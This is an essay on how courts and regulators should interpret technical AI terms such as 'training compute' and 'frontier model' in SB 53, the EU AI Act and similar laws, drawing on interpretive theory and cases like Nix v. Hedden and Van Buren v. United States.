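# Interpreting technical terms in AI governance texts by the usage of practitioners

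## Ordinary meaning, specialist meaning and the AI texts in question

Laws on artificial intelligence and the safety policies that AI companies publish take much of their vocabulary from the people who build AI systems. Researchers used "training", "fine-tuning" and "foundation model" before legislators did. When a dispute depends on the meaning of such a word, a court, regulator or company has to choose between the general reader's understanding and the specialist's. Courts have long faced that choice with the vocabulary of trades and sciences. The choice is harder with AI terms because their usage shifts from year to year and many of the specialists work for the companies being regulated.

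The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, covers a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A general reader could plausibly take "using" to include everything the developer's computers did to produce the finished model, including experiments and failed attempts. A training engineer might count only the arithmetic that adjusted this particular model and treat the failed attempts as research. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations on the model it released and another 3 × 10^25 on runs it abandoned. The law applies on the broad reading, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but not on the narrow reading, which counts only the first 8 × 10^25.

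"Computing power" also has a different everyday meaning, which is how fast a machine is. Here the unit is operations, so the term refers to a count rather than a speed. A careful general reader could work that out from the sentence alone, so general and specialist readers sometimes reach the same interpretation.

### What the technical words refer to

An AI model is a long list of numbers and a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a typed question, to produce an output. The numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and training is the process that sets them. The computer starts from more or less random values, runs an example from the training data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers call the first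 and usually largest stage pre-training, which uses broad data such as text from the web. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts.

All of this is arithmetic. A single step, such as one multiplication of two numbers with decimal points, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP; an integer operation is the same thing with whole numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, though which operations belong in the total is a matter of dispute. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26. (Engineers also write FLOPS, with a capital S, for operations per second. That is a speed, and mixing it up with the count is an easy mistake.)

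Legislators count operations as a proxy for what a model can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that capabilities tend to rise with training compute and that developers can estimate that compute before training starts. It also warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on layered proxies drift from their purpose. A capability evaluation is more direct. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and score the results, which depend partly on how hard the evaluators try to elicit the ability.

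### Kinds of meaning, and what a definition can do

Ordinary meaning is the sense a competent general reader would give a word in its context. Specialist meaning, which courts often call technical meaning, is the sense the word has among people who work in a particular field. A word is a term of art when people across the field use it in the same specialist sense. "Floating-point operation" is close to being a term of art. "Frontier model" is further from it, because practitioners use it for one of the most capable models of the day, and the models that qualify change with each major release. "AI agent" is even less settled. The European Commission notes in its published answers on the EU's AI law that the term has no legal definition and that people apply it to different kinds of things. The Commission also considers the law's definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" sufficient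 to cover agents, so an unsettled word doesn't necessarily leave a gap in the law.

A statutory definition is one that the legislature writes into the law itself. It overrides other meanings within its scope and can differ from specialist usage. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, for example, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Engineers adding up training compute normally leave out assignments, which store a value without calculating anything, but the Act's definition includes them.

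*Legal Considerations* argues that a law aimed at frontier models without defining them would have an unacceptably uncertain scope, so that some companies would overcomply out of caution while others would accidentally fall short and face punishment. Definitions are therefore useful, but their words also need interpreting. In SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model above the compute threshold, and a foundation model is one "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The legislature did not define "trained" or "broad", but it did specify that the compute count "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't argue that those later stages are excluded. Whether abandoned runs count is still unclear, because "include" can introduce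 either a complete list or a set of examples.

The same statute also uses "frontier" in its undefined sense. Its findings refer to smaller companies "behind the frontier", and one section requires a yearly review of the definition so that "frontier model" keeps applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Anyone carrying out that review has to know what the word means apart from the number in the definition. Practitioners' usage therefore still matters for judging whether the definition works, even though the definition excludes it from deciding who must comply.

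The EU's AI Act leads to the same regress. Its definition of "systemic risk" depends on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A reader applying this definition needs to know what counts as a recorded capability, and evaluators can disagree about that in good faith.

### Meaning, authority and fact

Disputes over technical words tend to confuse three questions: what a word means, who has the power to decide, and whether the facts of a case fit that meaning. All three arise for the developer with the abandoned runs. The question of meaning is whether those runs count towards "trained using". The question of authority is whether a judge, an agency or the legislature decides that. The question of fact is how many operations the runs used, which can be found in the company's own logs. An engineer who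 testifies about the logs may settle the number but have no special standing on what California's legislators intended. The engineer's evidence on how colleagues use the phrase "training run" bears on the meaning but doesn't decide it.

The authority behind a reading is what people most often mistake for a term's meaning. When a court accepts a regulator's reading of a law, it practises agency deference, a rule about which institution's reading prevails. The court's acceptance is no evidence of whether the regulator followed specialist usage.

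The US state laws show how far the two can separate, because their definitions of "frontier model" are nearly word for word the same and the people who apply them differ:

- In California only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, so a dispute about meaning would go to a judge. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out that department's role, which is to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It cannot make them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, and legislators struck that power out, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.
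- In New York a new office inside the Department of Financial Services implements the law, and the statute has a section on rulemaking authority, as the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.
- Illinois involves its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and from 2028 private auditors as well. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must report whether a developer has "substantially complied", which no auditor can do without first deciding what the words require.

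The same sentence could therefore be read differently in California, New York and Illinois even if engineers agree about usage. A recent executive order from the Trump administration goes further by setting up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" and letting the director of the National Security Agency decide the compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). That figure, at least, does not depend on how anyone interprets a term.

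Even when everyone agrees on what a term means, it can be unclear whether a particular model meets the definition. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model past 10^26 operations. Outsiders usually have to estimate such totals from whatever a company discloses. California's legislators recognized this problem and included, among the criteria for the yearly review, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Their definition of "frontier developer" also includes a person who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, so coverage can depend on a developer's plans and begin while the count is still well below the threshold.

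### The texts as they stand in December 2026

As a regulation, the EU AI Act applies directly in every member state. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine those providers only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security,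 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced models depend on "high-impact capabilities" and on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", a phrase quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts the generation of synthetic data towards the total, while SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

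California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Besides a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the law relies on phrases such as "material modifications" and "expert-level assistance" in making a weapon. It requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. The state can therefore argue against a narrow engineering sense of a term when that sense would exempt a dangerous model, though liberal construction can't make a model trained with less compute meet the threshold.

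New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* reported. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced the act's definition with California's, dropping a $100 million minimum for compute cost and the coverage of distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's online code.

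Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, into law on 6 July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act shares California's technical terms and adds a phrase from accounting, requiring audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors know what this phrase refers to, but it is much less clear that any standards or practices for AI model safety are generally accepted yet.

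According to the legislative digest printed with SB 53, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post documentation about the data used to train it, for systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. The scope of the duty depends on what counts as data used "to train" a system and as "substantial modification". The duty as summarised has no compute threshold, so these words matter to far more developers than SB 53 covers.

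Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". One required judgement about, among other things, whether a model showed "high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The other was temporary, to apply until the Department of Commerce replaced it, and set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^26 operations. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had exceeded that threshold at the time. The federal government has since rescinded the order, but the temporary definition remains in the statutes of three states.

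### Company frameworks with legal force

Safety frameworks are documents in which developers set capability levels for their models and the safeguards each level requires. They began as voluntary commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning that patchwork of self-regulation into a statutory system with duties and penalties. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with its own framework. New York and Illinois have adopted the same duty. Crowell & Moring reported that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework expressly designed to align with the three states' requirements.

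SB 53 gives legal force to wording that companies write themselves. A company may promise particular safeguards once a model reaches a level it labels "High capability". If it releases a model without them, claiming the model never reached that level, the Attorney General may have to argue in court about what "High capability" means. The company's engineers chose the words, which is a reason to follow their usage, but they published them for outsiders to rely on. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The law has no such exception for the failure to comply, so a developer that sincerely read its own framework too narrowly could still owe the penalty.

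## Legal and philosophical arguments for and against specialist meaning

Long before AI, courts had to decide whether to read terms in labour and pollution control law as specialists or as general readers would. Judges and scholars have developed fairly definite arguments about whose understanding should count. No argument settles the question for every word in a statute, because each depends on a factual premise, such as agreement among specialists, that can be true of some terms and not others.

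### The audience argument

US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter gave the argument for specialist meaning its classic form in *Some Reflections on the Reading of Statutes* (1947), an address to the New York City bar. He argued, roughly, that a legislature picks its words for the people who will have to act on them. When those people are specialists, the legislature knows they will take the words in their specialist sense. A judge who substitutes the general reader's sense therefore enforces something that neither the writers nor the readers had in mind. So judges should read a law as its intended readers would, whether those are specialists or the general public.

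Drafters often write with a specialist audience in mind. *Law's Audiences* (Louk 2019) cites the drafting manual of the US House of Representatives, which instructs staff to decide "who is supposed to get the message". It also cites interviews in which most of the staff who worked on the 2017 federal tax law described their readers as Treasury officials, professional preparers and tax-software companies. SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 also seems to be written for specialists, since few Californians will ever need to apply it.

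Frankfurter applied the idea in his dissent in the Highland Park case of 1951. A labour law barred the National Labor Relations Board from acting on a union's complaint unless the union's officers, and those of any "national or international labor organization" to which it belonged, had sworn that they were not Communists. The textile workers' officers had sworn this, but those of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), to which their union belonged, had not. People in labour relations called the CIO a federation and used "national" and "international" only for the unions within it. Justice Jackson, writing for the majority, held that the CIO was "in the speech of people a national union". Frankfurter answered that specialists had doubtless drafted the law, so its terms of art should keep their specialist sense unless something indicated otherwise.

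That answer shifts from the people who read the law to the people who write it, and these may be different groups. Engineers may be the main readers of a compute threshold that legislative staff wrote after hearing from lobbyists, academics and campaigners. Jackson also had a better reason than common speech to reject the specialist sense, because Congress wanted Communists out of union leadership at every level and that sense would have exempted the very top. According to *Felix Frankfurter*, a short Federalist Society video about Frankfurter's lecture, he himself listed legislative purpose among a judge's tools.

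Identifying a law's audience can be as hard as interpreting its words. Louk discusses the case of Yates, a commercial fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard to avoid a penalty. Prosecutors charged him under a law passed after the Enron accounting scandal, which forbids destroying a "tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2015. Justice Ginsburg's lead opinion treated the law as one about financial crime and record-keeping, while four dissenters gave the phrase its everyday sense, which covers a fish. Louk thinks the justices' underlying disagreement was about the law's audience. But deciding whether the law addressed fishermen required first deciding what "tangible object" covered. SB 53 could create the same circularity, because whether it addresses a small company that adapts someone else's model depends partly on what "trained"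 covers.

The specialist readers of a law may be lawyers and regulators rather than technical experts. Ross argued in *The Limited Relevance of Plain Meaning* (1995) that most non-criminal federal statutes concern a small community of lawyers, regulators and regulated firms, so ordinary meaning should only break ties. Ross's main example is a water-pollution law that defined "pollutant" to include "radioactive materials". The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the law did not cover discharges from nuclear plants that already had their own regulator, because the legislative history showed that Congress did not want two agencies supervising them. According to Ross, everyone in the field understood this. A physicist reading the definition would have reached the opposite result, since the discharges were radioactive. Ross's community shared knowledge of the political background, which a compliance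 lawyer at an AI company may have when the company's engineers do not.

Blatt (2001), in *Interpretive Communities*, argues that judges should usually adopt the perspective of the community responsible for an issue, which for most policy questions means specialised professionals in government. On this view, judges might read a compute threshold as public officials understand it, which could differ from how the companies they supervise understand it.

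### Technical subjects and expert reference

In *Reading Law* (2012), Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and lexicographer Bryan Garner presume that words carry their ordinary meaning, but they make an exception where a law deals with a scientific or technical subject. They argue that every serious field develops its own vocabulary and that people writing about the field tend to use it, so "a specialized meaning is to be expected".

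Scalia and Garner cite with approval a Wisconsin appeals court's decision to read an everyday word in its technical legal sense. A state law made it a crime to give a court officer false information "for a consideration". A defendant lied about previous convictions and got lower bail. In everyday English the lower bail might count as a consideration, but lawyers use the word for something given in an agreed exchange, and nobody had agreed to exchange anything.

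AI laws are difficult to interpret by specialist usage because they draw on several fields at once. "Floating-point operation" comes from computing, "material modification" comes more from law than from computing, and "broad data set" may belong to no field. Some words also have more than one technical sense. Edgar (2021), in *Reading Laws in the Digital Age*, observes that law and computer science define "access" and "authorization" differently, and warns judges against assuming that the legal sense of such a word is the technical one. A law's technical subject therefore makes it more likely that a term has a specialist sense, but does not show which field's sense applies.

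The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the trees apart and his use of the word depended on theirs. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, most people who own gold rings cannot test for gold, and by "gold" they mean whatever people with the tests would identify as gold. If general readers defer to experts in the same way when they use a legal word, then the experts' classification is already part of its ordinary meaning, and a judge who follows the experts has not departed from ordinary usage.

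This argument works best where experts have something to discover. Chemists can discover that a yellow metal is not gold by examining its structure, but no hidden structure separates "frontier models" from other models. Practitioners draw that line by convention and could draw it elsewhere. The argument also depends on general readers deferring to experts, which they do selectively. Shoppers who know that botanists classify the tomato as a fruit still look for it among the vegetables. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) reports experiments on whether lay readers defer to experts when they read laws.

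Putnam's argument supports deferring to engineers on what a floating-point operation is, and perhaps on whether a given process changes a model's weights. It provides much less support for deferring to them on what "broad" or "substantial" means.

### Predictability for those who must comply

People should be able to find out what a law requires before they act. AI developers plan their work in engineering terms, so a court that adopts those terms gives them the clearest warning. Edgar uses this argument to defend the Supreme Court's technical reading of "access" in Van Buren v. United States (2021), and argues that such a reading especially helps security researchers understand and comply with the law.

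The argument supports having a consistent rule, but specialist meaning is only one candidate for that rule. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue has lawyers to advise it on how a court is likely to read SB 53, and if they knew that courts always preferred the ordinary meaning, they could plan around that too. Louk reports that even experienced lawyers cannot easily predict which interpretive methods a court will choose. The engineers' meaning has an advantage where a company must make many small decisions without legal advice, such as which jobs on a computing cluster to log as training, but only if the engineers agree on that meaning.

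### Arguments for looking beyond the specialists

AI laws are also meant for people who will never train a model. Residents elect the legislature, bear the risks and read the documents that companies must publish, so they have a claim to hold companies to the words as residents understand them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, quoted by Tobia and colleagues, describes judges who follow the text as "agents of the people rather than of Congress".

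McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, offer a reply, though their subject is the US Constitution. They argue that the public that chose the ratifiers needed only a general understanding of the text, while the officials who had to carry it out needed precision. This reasoning fits the compute threshold well, because a resident who believes that SB 53 covers "the biggest models" is right in substance, and an engineer's view of the count is consistent with that belief. It fits a published safety framework badly, because the public needs to know what the company has promised. If "High capability" has a sense that only the company's evaluation team could know, the public learns very little from the published framework. The protective argument is therefore strong for disclosures and public promises but weak for units of measurement.

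Another objection is that specialists may not share a single usage, as the European Commission found with "AI agent". This defeats specialist meaning only where specialists disagree about the case being decided. Engineers may disagree about whether "training compute" includes small experiments but all agree that it includes the main pre-training run. Even when specialists do disagree about the case, a judge can't always use ordinary meaning instead. "Fine-tuning a model" has no everyday sense, so a judge would have to work from the rest of the statute and its purpose.

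Even a meaning that practitioners agree on may not suit a law's purpose. Researchers draw distinctions to compare methods or repeat results, while legislators use the same words to decide who owes a duty. Suppose a developer has an older model write practice problems, using 2 × 10^25 operations, and then uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a new model on them. A paper comparing training methods could sensibly report only the second figure. But the practice problems made the new model more capable, and legislators count operations to identify capable models. That is a reason to include both figures, which add up to 1.1 × 10^26, above California's threshold of 10^26.

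The same purpose gives less reason to count the abandoned runs described earlier. If the developer reused nothing from them, they contributed nothing directly to the released model's weights, although they may have taught its engineers what to avoid. Here the narrow engineering usage may serve the law well. The mismatch between research and regulation does not always favour the broader reading, so interpreters should check it term by term.

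A stronger objection to relying on practitioners' usage is that regulated firms can influence it. Many of the people who could testify about AI usage work for companies whose duties depend on it. If courts followed practitioners' prevailing usage, a few large developers could narrow a law by reporting "training compute" in a narrower sense until everyone else copied them. This could happen without bad faith, because company lawyers would naturally prefer documents that use the narrower sense. Usage from before anyone proposed the law is much safer evidence, as is usage in textbooks or in papers by people whom the law doesn't regulate. A company's earlier statements can also help, because a company that advertised an enormous training run to investors will struggle to argue later that most of it wasn't training.

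### The rules in three legal orders

US courts start with ordinary meaning. *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning* (Basile 2024) quotes the Supreme Court's 2007 formula that courts use ordinary meaning "unless context requires a different result". This exception allows for technical meanings. According to Tobia and colleagues, a large majority of the justices now accept that ordinary meaning comes first but still openly disagree about when a technical meaning should replace it.

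However, the leading AI statutes in the United States are state laws, and states can set their own rules of interpretation. Louk notes that some have enacted such rules for particular trades or audiences. California's Civil Code requires readers to give technical words their "peculiar and appropriate meaning". AB 2013, on training data, is part of that code. SB 53's main provisions are in the Business and Professions Code, so the rule does not govern them directly, though a California court could apply the same principle.

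In international law, a party that claims an unusual meaning for a term must prove it. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties starts from the ordinary meaning of the terms in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(4) allows a special meaning "if it is established that the parties so intended". In a 1933 case, Norway argued that "Greenland" in certain documents meant only the colonised part of the island. The international court in The Hague held that Norway had to prove this, since maps used the name for the whole island. The convention applies to agreements such as the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, but not to SB 53 or the EU AI Act. Under the convention, a survey of how engineers use a term would matter only as evidence of what the states intended.

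The AI Act exists in 24 official languages, and each version is equally authentic. The EU's Court of Justice held in CILFIT (1982) that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions, and that EU law has its own terminology. In Ekro (1984), a dispute over export refunds for cuts of beef, it added that a term that makes no reference to national law must normally have an independent and uniform meaning across the member states. Lawyers call this autonomous interpretation. It mainly excludes national legal meanings, so a German court cannot simply apply the German legal sense of a word. For undefined terms, the court generally considers the usual meaning in everyday language, together with context and purpose.

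A court can still consider specialist usage as part of the context, but that usage has to carry over into the other language versions. AI engineers mostly write in English, and a convention about the English phrase "training compute" may have no counterpart in the Greek or Finnish text. A developer relying on that convention before the EU Court of Justice would do better to show that it fits the provision's purpose than that engineers follow it.

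### Usage at enactment or usage now

Specialist usage changes over time, so a court that follows it must also decide which period's usage applies. Scalia and Garner hold that words keep the meaning they had when the legislature adopted the text. They cite an example from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, of an old law that forbade clergy to "purchase provisions at Rome". Later readers might think the law banned buying food there, but "provisions" then meant nominations to church offices, and the law was aimed at people who bought them.

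Supporters of fixing a term's meaning at enactment rely mainly on a democratic argument. Giving enacted words a new meaning changes the law, which is a job for elected legislators and officials acting under their authority. The argument has extra force for AI, where a drifting meaning would let the people who shape technical usage change the law. But fixing the meaning can make a text harder for later readers to understand. Popkin, in *Law and Linguistics*, lists historical and future readers among a statute's possible audiences, and an engineer who joins a company in 2032 may not know how practitioners used a term in 2025.

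A term with a fixed meaning can still cover new things. If "training" in a 2025 statute means the process that sets a model's weights, the statute covers a new way of setting weights invented in 2028, although no legislator could have had it in mind. But if engineers start to say they are "training" a model when they give it a file of notes to consult without changing its weights, their new usage does not bring that within the statute. Scalia and Garner describe this as the difference between changing a meaning and applying a stable meaning to new facts.

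Some expressions can refer to different things over time without changing their meaning. The "most advanced" models in the EU Act's definition of high-impact capabilities will be different models each year, just as "the tallest building in the city" can come to refer to a new tower. A judge can hold the meaning of such a phrase constant and still need current evidence to apply it.

Other legal orders more readily allow a term's meaning to change over time. The International Court of Justice held in 2009 that "comercio", in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, covered modern passenger tourism. It reasoned that states which use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration normally expect its meaning to evolve. CILFIT likewise requires courts to consider how far EU law has evolved by the date they apply a provision.

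When a law copies a definition from an earlier source, it is uncertain which period's usage should determine the meaning. Frankfurter, in a line that Scalia and Garner quote, wrote that a word transplanted from another legal source "brings the old soil with it". New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model in March 2026, and California's compute figure matches one in a federal order from October 2023. An argument about what engineers meant by those words could therefore rely on usage from the year of New York's definition, California's definition or the federal order.

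### Five questions for a disputed term

The arguments above suggest five things to ask before reading a word in an AI law or safety framework as specialists do:

1. **Whom does the text address?** The answer can differ between provisions of one law. SB 53's compute threshold speaks mainly to developers and their advisers, while the framework that a developer must publish also speaks to people outside the company.
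2. **Does a settled usage exist?** It has to cover the point in dispute. Proof that engineers agree on how to count the final training run would not show that they agree about abandoned ones. Without agreement on that point there is no specialist meaning to follow.
3. **Did the usage exist at enactment?** For SB 53 the latest safe date is September 2025, and evidence from before the bill is better still. For a company's framework, the natural date is that of the version containing the promise.
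4. **Does the text displace it?** In practice a reader should check this first, because a clear definition can end the inquiry, as the EU Act's does for assignments and SB 53's list does for the later stages of training.
5. **Does the usage serve the law's purpose?** Popkin suggests that lawyers should ask what meaning a text "can bear", and purpose helps only in choosing among such meanings. It could favour counting the operations spent on practice problems, if "trained using" can bear that reading. It could not bring in a model whose total, on every available reading, falls short of 10^26.

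## Court decisions where specialist and ordinary meaning diverged

Seven decisions issued between 1824 and 2024 show how judges have handled words that specialists and general readers understood differently. Six come from US courts and one from the International Court of Justice. They are selected disputes, mostly appeals, and lawyers remember them partly because the two readings led to different results. They therefore can't show how often courts follow specialists, but they are better evidence of what judges accept as proof of specialist usage.

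### Tea and tomatoes at the customs house

Customs law produced many early disputes because a tariff sets different rates for goods with similar names. The Supreme Court case *Two Hundred Chests of Tea* (1824) concerned the word "bohea", the name of a black tea. Importers owed 12 cents a pound on bohea and 25 cents on souchong and other black teas. A merchant named Smith brought tea from Canton to New York in 1819 and declared it as bohea. Two hundred chests went on to Boston, where the customs collector seized them. The government argued that the tea was congo, a more expensive black tea, and that true bohea was a pure leaf with its own name in China. Smith's lawyers answered that in American trade "bohea" meant the cheap black tea that merchants sold under that name, whatever leaves it contained.

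Justice Story ruled for Smith. He wrote that Congress was taxing trade and so used the names merchants used, and that it did not suppose merchants to be "naturalists, or geologists, or botanists". The botanists' sense would have helped Smith too, since "bohea" meant black teas in general in the scientific works before the court.

The harder conflict was between two groups of traders. Witnesses from Boston swore that the chests held pure congo, and equally experienced witnesses from New York swore that they held common bohea. Story thought the Boston witnesses were probably describing the kind of leaf and the New Yorkers its market name, which determined the tariff. Prices supported the New Yorkers. Smith's tea had cost the usual bohea price in China and sold in New York for 31 to 36½ cents a pound, when congo sold for 48.

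Engineers who disagree about "training compute" could similarly be using the term in different senses. One may mean the computation the processors performed, and another may mean what a technical report would list under that heading.

Merchants' usage also set the test in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), but the importers failed to prove that the trade gave the words a special meaning. The tariff put a 10 per cent duty on vegetables and let fruit in free, and the Nix family wanted back the duty they had paid on tomatoes from the West Indies. Their lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables" and asked two men with 30 years in the produce business whether the words had any special meaning in trade. One said they did not. The other said the definitions were correct as far as they went, and added that traders used "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants containing seeds. His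 answer gave the importers some support, but it did not establish that traders called everything with seeds a fruit.

The importers had called the right kind of expert, but the Supreme Court took both answers to mean that the words had no special trade meaning, so it applied the ordinary one. Justice Gray wrote that judges already know the ordinary meaning of English words and that dictionaries only help their memory. He accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit, but reasoned that they are vegetables in ordinary usage because people eat them with the main course and not for dessert.

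### A company's own job descriptions

Specialist meaning prevailed again in the Supreme Court's *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), against a company that had helped to supply that meaning. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women whose jobs demand equal skill, effort and responsibility and who work under "similar working conditions". Corning paid the men who inspected glass at night a higher base wage than the women who did the same work by day, and also paid a separate bonus for night work. It argued that day and night work involved different working conditions.

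In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan*, Justice Marshall conceded that a layman might well count the time of day as a working condition. But in job evaluation, the method many companies used to score jobs and set pay, the phrase covered only surroundings, such as fumes, and physical hazards. Under the lay meaning, the government would have failed to show that the day and night jobs were equal. The Court adopted the job evaluators' meaning, so Corning had to prove that something other than sex explained the higher night pay, and it could not. The pay gap dated from the 1920s, when state law kept women off the night shift and men would not inspect glass at women's rates.

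To support the specialist sense, Marshall first cited the drafting history of the Act. The original bill referred only to equal skills. Industry witnesses complained that this was too vague and asked Congress to use the vocabulary of job evaluation. A Corning representative explained the four factors scored in job evaluation plans, and Congress put all four into the Act. Corning's plans had rated day and night inspection as equal in working conditions, and its manager of job evaluation testified that the time of day did not count as a working condition. Marshall also cited a 1955 textbook and two government manuals. The manuals date from 1965 and 1970, so they are weaker evidence of what Congress adopted in 1963.

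A sponsor of the bill had told the House that "hours of work, difference in shift" would fall within working conditions, which supported Corning's reading. A trial judge in the Middle District of Pennsylvania had also ruled for the company in *Hodgson v. Corning Glass Works* (1972), although Corning's own expert had called the time of day a wage condition rather than a working condition. Proof of specialist usage did not persuade that judge. The Supreme Court had a stronger reason to follow that usage, because it could trace the phrase from industry's plans into the text of the Act, but three justices still dissented.

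The case is a partial answer to the worry that regulated firms will shape specialist usage to suit themselves, because Corning had settled on its usage for its own purposes before it had any reason to want a different one.

### Van Buren and the computing sense of "access"

The defendant in the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) was a police sergeant in Georgia. As part of an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate. Van Buren used his own valid credentials to find the record in a police database, though he knew his department allowed such searches only for law enforcement. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer, and he received an 18-month sentence.

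The Act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to a computer to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Both sides agreed that Van Buren had permission to use the database and to retrieve licence-plate records from it, but they disagreed about whether he was "entitled so to obtain" this particular record.

Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, started with the word "so". She reasoned that it refers back to something already stated, and that the only way of obtaining information stated in the definition is by using a computer that one may access. The test is therefore whether a person may reach the information by computer at all. A worker who may open Folder Y commits no crime under this provision by opening it for a bad reason, but does commit one by getting into Folder X, which is off limits. The government argued that "so" also brought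 in limits on the circumstances, such as a workplace rule about purposes. Barrett objected that the definition stated no such limits.

The government also objected that her reading made "so" redundant. She answered that without the word, someone who hacked into an electronic personnel file could argue in his defence that he was entitled to see the paper copy.

Barrett turned to specialist meaning only after this. The government had argued that any ordinary speaker of English would say Van Buren exceeded his authorized access. Barrett allowed that this might have had force if the Act had not defined the phrase, and added that her reading was "perfectly consistent" with how an "appropriately informed" speaker would understand it. In computing, accessing something means entering a system or a part of one, such as a file or folder, so exceeding one's access would mean entering a part that is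 closed.

Her evidence for this usage was seven dictionaries, four general and three about computing. Only one, a computing handbook from 1980, is older than the 1986 definition she was interpreting, and the latest is from 2008. This is thin evidence for a court that looks to usage at the time of enactment, though the dissent did not deny that "access" could have a technical sense.

Barrett returned to the computing sense when she discussed the structure of the Act. Under her "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter an area within it. The test treats outside hackers and prying insiders alike, and it fits the idea of access as entry. She also relied on Congress's deletion of a reference to unauthorized "purposes" in 1986. She warned that the government's reading would make employees criminals for reading the news on a work computer,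 though she said the text had already settled the case.

Ohm argues in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* that the decision rested mainly on the words "entitled so to", more than on "access", and that the technical dictionaries informed the Court's picture of a computer as a set of areas. Edgar finds both readings of "so" plausible and thinks the justices' real disagreement was over whether to read the Act as lawyers or as technologists.

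Ohm's account fits the reasoning better. The argument from "so" is enough to clear Van Buren without the passage on "access". The computing sense of "access" would not clear him on its own, because everyone agreed he had entered the database with permission, and the question would then be whether he was entitled to the record. Edgar may still be right about why the majority found the picture of a gate so natural. But a lawyer who cites the case for following specialists should admit that specialist usage supported a conclusion Barrett had already drawn from the statutory definition.

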